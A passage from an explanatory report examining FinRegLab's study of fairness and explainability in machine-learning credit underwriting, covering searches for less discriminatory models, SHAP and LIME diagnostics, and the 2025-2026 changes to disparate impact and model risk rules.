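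Dropping a feature achieves little when hundreds of others contain much of the same information, because the retrained model can rebuild the pattern from them. The automated search over features and settings also leaves features out, but it builds many candidate models and keeps those that perform well. The comparison also somewhat understated the potential of feature-dropping, because the researchers followed the recommendations mechanically, whereas a lender's analysts would probably revise the model several times. For the logistic regression, dropping features sometimes improved both accuracy and fairness, but the researchers had let an algorithm choose replacements for the dropped features.

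At a 20% cut-off, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of White applicants, an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.72. The fairest model from one automated method approved 66% of minority applicants and 80% of White applicants, an AIR of 0.83. The fairest models from the other two methods approved 67% and 78% (an AIR of 0.86) and 76% and 86% (an AIR of 0.88).

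The highest of these ratios is not necessarily the best result, because a lender can raise the AIR without changing the model, simply by approving riskier people. In FinRegLab's data, the AIR reached 0.8 at a cut-off between 30% and 40%. Minority applicants made up about a fifth of the test sample, so the model with an AIR of 0.88 approved about 10 percentage points more of all applicants than before, while the other two approved about 4 and 2 points more. Comparing the models at equal overall approval rates would have shown how much of the improvement came from ranking applicants better rather than from approving more of them. All three models also approved more people who later defaulted, which is bad for the lender and can be bad for the borrower.

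Still, the best alternatives to XGBoost had an AIR of about 0.8 and an AUC of about 0.85, and the original logistic regression was worse on both. A lender replacing a simple model with a complex one might therefore be able to improve both, though lenders' existing simple models have often been revised over decades.

The researchers evaluated their own method alongside the companies', but the case for automation does not depend on that method, because the two commercial ones performed about as well. No method was best throughout, and FinRegLab suspects that each did best on the fairness metric it was designed to improve.

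### New applicants and missing race data

To test whether the fairer models would still be an improvement if the applicants changed, FinRegLab built a second sample with more people from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. The minority share rose from 20% to 28%, and default rates rose to 34% for minority applicants and 19% for the others. Accuracy and fairness both got worse, but the alternative models kept most of their advantage over the originals. Searching again for fairer models on the new data brought little further improvement.

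The researchers also tested whether companies could search for fairer models without the race data for these new applicants. The two automated methods that took part still found fairer models, but lost another 1 to 2 points of AUC for the same fairness. FinRegLab calls the value of the race data surprisingly small, but the search on the new sample lowered AUC by about 3 points even with that data, so the extra loss is a third to two thirds as large. Both methods also relied on predictions of race, so the result does not show what a search without any racial information could achieve. The company that searched over features and settings on the original data came closer to such a search, because race was used only to compare the finished models.

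### What lenders will accept

Later research supports FinRegLab's criticism of dropping features but suggests that many lenders would reject its fairest models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how financial institutions look for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs). Most described removing one feature at a time and retraining, although several said this no longer works for complex models. One engineer had found a method based on adversarial networks far more effective. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest within 1% to 2% of the original's performance, while others would accept no loss in performance.

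A loss of 2.5 points from an AUC of 0.871 is nearly 3%, so even the more flexible firms might reject such a model. They could choose a model from the menu that loses less AUC, but FinRegLab's headline figure does not show how much fairer a model could be if it lost only 1 point. One vendor questioned strict limits on lost performance, telling Black and colleagues that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it and asking why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce disparities.

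The methods also differ in legal risk. Many lenders avoid using race anywhere in model development, which would rule out joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing as FinRegLab tested them. Some were comfortable using race, but only to choose among models they had already trained. Those lenders could use the company's search over features and settings.

Lenders could also look beyond a single type of model. In FinRegLab's baselines, replacing XGBoost with the larger neural network raises the AIR by 8 points and lowers the AUC by about 1 point, with no special search. The comparison overstates the neural network's advantage because its cut-off was looser and its SMD was similar, but it still supports the proposal in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) to search across model types as well as within one.

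Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, fix the performance a lender requires and look for the smallest disparity a model can have while meeting it. On consumer finance data, they found that models can have larger disparities than the lender's requirements make necessary. This approach is closer to the legal question than FinRegLab's menu, because a very fair model with poor accuracy might not serve the lender's need.

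A lender also has to decide when to stop looking. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied the simplest kind of search, in which a lender repeats a partly random training process and keeps the fairest acceptable model. The expected benefit of one more attempt is the chance that it beats the best model so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. Nobody knows that chance exactly, but the researchers derived an upper limit for it after $t$ models:

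$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

The limit holds throughout the search with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 11% after 61 models. The lender can stop searching once the limit multiplied by the largest plausible improvement is too small to justify the cost of another model.

On public credit, housing and employment data, each new model after about the first 60 reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. In several cases, the gains became this small after fewer than ten models. But the guarantee applies only to repeats of the same training process. If repeating that process no longer helps much, a lender might still find a fairer model by collecting different data or changing what the algorithm optimises.

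### Whether a higher approval ratio is fairer

All of these searches treat a smaller gap between groups as an improvement. But a gap in approval rates may partly reflect real differences in risk. Kumar and colleagues point out that courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants rather than all applicants. FinRegLab did one comparison of this kind, sorting people by whether they were above or below the median on each of XGBoost's five most important features and comparing the groups within each combination. The gap in average predicted risk shrank from 12 points to 2.

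The disappearance of the racial gap after controlling for applicants' features is less reassuring than it looks, because a race-blind model gives the same prediction to any two applicants with identical features. Controlling for enough features will therefore make the gap disappear from any such model, even one whose predictions are systematically wrong for one group.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by examining the profits on 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, but loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%, so Black borrowers and men had been paying too little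 relative to their risk.

The gaps did not seem to come from the lender deliberately accepting lower returns on safer loans, since it had set higher target returns for Black borrowers and men. Shopping around did not seem to be the cause either, because a simulation in which all approved applicants took the first loan they had asked for produced similar gaps. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a race- and gender-blind XGBoost model on the same features. The model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's interest rates also appeared to underestimate risk for Black borrowers, who defaulted more often than White borrowers paying the same rate.

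Adding race and gender to the model corrected these errors but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. It would also have lowered approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Coots and colleagues note that fair lending law would bar lenders from using such a model.

If FinRegLab's XGBoost model made similar errors, a search that raised the AIR by lowering minority applicants' predicted risk could make those errors worse. FinRegLab reported seven fairness metrics, but none compares predicted with actual default rates within each group, so its results cannot show whether the fairer models corrected overestimates of minority applicants' risk or introduced underestimates. A lender choosing among alternative models could check this before adopting one.

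There is still reason to search for fairer models despite the audit's findings. The audit covers one lender's pricing, relies on inferred race, and could not detect a lender that rejected creditworthy minority applicants but priced the loans it made correctly. It also measures risk by defaults, some of which past overcharging may have caused. A platform could also be liable under disparate impact law for rejecting Black applicants whom an equally accurate model would have approved, even if it undercharged its Black borrowers relative to their risk.

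## How the study was received and what became of the rules it addressed

A credit model that works well at launch can get worse as applicants or the economy change. Bank regulators therefore expect lenders to understand a model before using it and to monitor it afterwards. In the July 2023 edition of the study, FinRegLab added a chapter on whether diagnostic tools can help lenders do this. FinRegLab asked the companies which ten features mattered most to each baseline model overall. It then gave them data on applicants from other years and asked what could explain the change in the model's behaviour.

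### Explaining a model's behaviour over time

All seven companies answered the first question, one of them twice, and the researchers added three open-source tools. Of these eleven tools, six used SHAP, three used permutation importance, one used LIME, and one used counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to an applicant's record that would reverse the decision. The researchers ran the perturbation test on each list, again with random and closely correlated features as benchmarks.

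The SHAP lists beat both benchmarks in 14 of 16 cases across the logistic regression, the larger neural network and XGBoost, and both failures were on XGBoost. Permutation importance did well on the logistic regression, but only one of its three lists passed on each complex model. A tool can fail even when it names an important feature, because the same change can help one applicant and hurt another in a complex model, and the tool may give the wrong direction. One company declined to give directions for this reason.

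On the complex models, two SHAP lists shared an average of 2.7 of their ten features, but 8.0 after FinRegLab grouped the features by type of credit information. Much of the disagreement among SHAP tools therefore came from their listing different but similar features. The same grouping raised agreement between the LIME and counterfactual lists only from 1.0 to 3.0. FinRegLab advises lenders to group highly correlated features before judging what a model relies on.

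For the second question, the researchers mixed applicants from 2010 and 2015. Their default rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of the original applicants, but the average predicted risk rose by only 0.8 points in the simple baseline models and 0.6 in the complex ones. AUC fell by 1.7 points in the simple models and 1.4 in the complex ones. The complex models were no more fragile than the simple ones, though the change in applicants was too mild to show how either would perform in a severe recession.

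To test an explanation, the researchers resampled the original applicants until the ten named features had roughly the same distribution as in the new data. They then measured how much of the real change in the model's behaviour this reproduced, with 100% being a perfect match.

| How the tool chose ten features | Change in average prediction, simple models | Change in average prediction, complex models | Fall in AUC, simple models | Fall in AUC, complex models |
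|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% | 147% | 29% | 26% |
| Permutation importance | 67% | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| LIME or counterfactuals | 54% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Largest shift in the feature's values | 94% | 302% | 36% | 36% |
| Largest change in the feature's importance | 217% | 89% | 97% | 71% |
| Random choice | 4% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

In its summary, FinRegLab credits all the tools with identifying the sources of change. That is too generous to the LIME and counterfactual lists, which reproduced only 11% to 18% of the change in the complex models' predictions. According to the chapter itself, the lists at the bottom of this range did not appear to identify the drivers. A figure of 302% is also a poor match. FinRegLab explains that the named features pushed predictions up while others pushed them down. The ratio is also large partly because the actual change was small, and the overshoot is only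 about 1.2 percentage points of predicted risk.

FinRegLab also concludes that tools with access to the new data did not systematically do better than the original lists. However, the table suggests that they did better at explaining the loss of accuracy. Features whose importance had changed reproduced 71% to 97% of the fall in AUC, while the original SHAP lists reproduced less than 30%. FinRegLab's conclusion relies on another test, in which small models built from only the ten named features lost about as much accuracy as the full models. But ten random features reproduced 65% to 87% of the loss in that test, so it hardly distinguishes good lists from bad ones. To find out why a model has become less accurate, a lender would probably do better to recalculate feature importance on recent data than to consult a list from the model's launch, although only two tools used this approach.

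### Advice to regulators

For its December 2023 policy analysis, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, FinRegLab then convened three working groups with more than 75 experts from lenders, technology companies, advocacy organisations and research institutions. Employees of Capital One and Citi helped lead the discussions. The experts still disagreed about whether the information a lender gets about a complex model from diagnostic tools can replace what it could learn from a traditional model.

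In its summary of the project, FinRegLab named four areas where guidance would help. Regulators could explain when and how lenders should search for less discriminatory alternatives, and whether they may use debiasing techniques that draw on demographic data. They could also define the qualities of a good explainability tool. The fourth area was governance, including how to validate models bought from vendors and what to expect of lenders that are not banks. FinRegLab wanted regulators to influence practice before they wrote more detailed and binding standards.

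FinRegLab's case for machine learning rests partly on its potential to help people whom current credit scores leave out. About 20% of American adults lack enough credit history for the most widely used scores. The share is almost 30% among Black and Hispanic adults and about 16% among White and Asian adults. New kinds of data, such as bank account records, might help lenders assess people without enough credit history. The study provides no direct evidence for this because all its models' inputs came from a credit bureau. FinRegLab left the effect of other data to future research.

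### Who took up the study

In January 2024, FinRegLab hosted a webinar with senior federal financial regulators on the use of AI in finance, including credit underwriting. The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, had earlier co-hosted a conference connected with the project. These events gave the researchers access to policymakers, but taking part did not commit any agency to the study's findings.

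The study received its warmest endorsement before it had any findings. In *Finally, An Independent Study Of AI And Fair Lending*, Budzik (2021) praised FinRegLab as an "honest broker" between industry and regulators. He was writing for Zest AI, one of the participants, and hoped the results would make people used to traditional methods more comfortable with machine learning, which would also help the company's business.

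Academic researchers, such as Cheon and Shanklin and their colleagues, have mostly examined similar methods without FinRegLab's data. They found weaknesses in the kinds of tools and tests FinRegLab used but did not check its numbers. That would be difficult for an outsider because the records belong to a credit bureau and the published results do not identify which company produced which answer.

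### Simple models or explained models

A more basic objection is that lenders should not use models that need a separate tool to explain them. Blattner and Spiess had argued against such a restriction before they published the study, in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), which they wrote with the economist Scott Nelson. The paper analyses a regulator that can absorb only limited information about a lender's model and cares about something the lender partly neglects, such as racial disparities. The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to understand completely or allow complex models and audit them with an explanation tool.

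The first option gives the regulator full control but reduces accuracy, which both sides value. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove that this is inefficient when the two sides' interests are close enough and the best possible model is complex enough. How much an audit helps depends on its design. A tool that can report only four features and tries to summarise the model's average behaviour may report late payments and balances, on which lender and regulator largely agree. It would omit a feature that barely changes the average prediction but widens the racial gap. A tool aimed at disparities would report that feature. In the paper's application to consumer lending, complex models with targeted audits served both the lender and the regulator better than simple, transparent models did.

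FinRegLab's own tests complicate this solution, because with XGBoost, changing the features that tools identified as drivers of a disparity rarely narrowed the gap in approvals. But a regulator could still measure the gap and ask the lender for a fairer model without knowing what caused it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it may not know where. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, as credit records do. When the credit scoring company FICO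 held a contest in 2018 for explanations of black-box models, her team instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes.

Some interpretable models would remove several of the problems FinRegLab found. In an additive model, for instance, the risk score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature: $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. The Shapley value of a feature is then simply

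$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the average of $g_i$ in the comparison group. A lender can calculate this exactly, and there are no interactions to divide among features. Two competent tools would give the same reasons if they used the same comparison group. The choice of group would still matter, however, and an applicant might still be unable to change the features on the list.

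Much then depends on how much accuracy a lender gives up by using an interpretable model. FinRegLab's logistic regression may overstate the loss, because the team tuned it less than XGBoost. The more transparent company model with 20 features is a better guide. Its AUC was at most 2.7 points below the best, about half the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost, and a carefully built additive model with more features might have narrowed the difference further. FICO's contest data had only 23 features, so Rudin's success there does not show what would happen with 652. On FinRegLab's evidence, a lender should at least try an interpretable model before concluding that it needs a complex one.

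### Notices after the circular

Lenders must still give rejected applicants reasons, but the government has withdrawn its advice on how to do this when they use complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms for credit decisions cannot excuse a violation by claiming that the technology is too opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists this circular and dozens of other documents as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, including Circular 2023-03, on the proper use of the sample forms for notices.

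Both circulars interpreted existing law, so their withdrawal did not repeal the requirement to send notices. In April 2026, the CFPB amended three parts of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but did not change the notice provisions. FinRegLab's results on rejections therefore remain directly relevant to a legal duty. A lender that uses LIME to explain a model with hundreds of features, or that ranks SHAP values by absolute size, still risks giving applicants the wrong reasons.

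### Weaker expectations for model risk

The standards behind the 2023 chapter have changed more. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect its principles to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from these principles, but the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

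The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to underwriting models like those in the study. The agencies allow for complex models, writing that for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. They also mention testing on data from other periods and continued monitoring after launch, the two activities FinRegLab tried to support. They expect banks to validate vendors' products too, even when the vendor keeps its code secret.

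FinRegLab's model risk results can thus help a large bank decide what counts as good practice, but they no longer correspond to a detailed set of supervisory expectations. FinRegLab had also hoped for clearer standards for nonbank lenders, but the revised guidance is for banks and generally excludes smaller ones.

### Disparate impact in dispute

The search for less discriminatory alternatives has lost most of its federal backing for credit cards, the product FinRegLab studied. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, deleted the "effects test" that had been in Regulation B since 1977. The CFPB now reads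 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

SolasAI, one of the companies in the study, sued the CFPB over the rule in May 2026, along with two nonprofits and the statistical consultancy BLDS. The plaintiffs argue that the statute permits disparate impact claims, so the CFPB had no authority to rule them out. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes SolasAI and BLDS as private companies. SolasAI has a commercial interest in the outcome, since lenders have more reason to buy its software if they can face legal penalties for overlooking a fairer model.

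The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. It thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October. Rouzer (2026) reports the filing in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents both groups.

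For now, a card lender that ignores a fairer, equally accurate model does not violate Regulation B. A lender that trains its model with data on race may be in a weaker position than before, because the ban on disparate treatment remains and the lender can no longer cite the effects test as a reason for using the data. This makes joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing harder to defend than the automated search over features and model settings.

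Lenders may still need such a search. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on disparate impact in housing covers mortgages, and the CFPB cannot overturn it by amending Regulation B. Some states also have their own laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules against discrimination, and warns that the differences will make compliance difficult for banks. A national card lender could therefore have to look for fairer models to satisfy some states, even though the federal regulator no longer asks for them.
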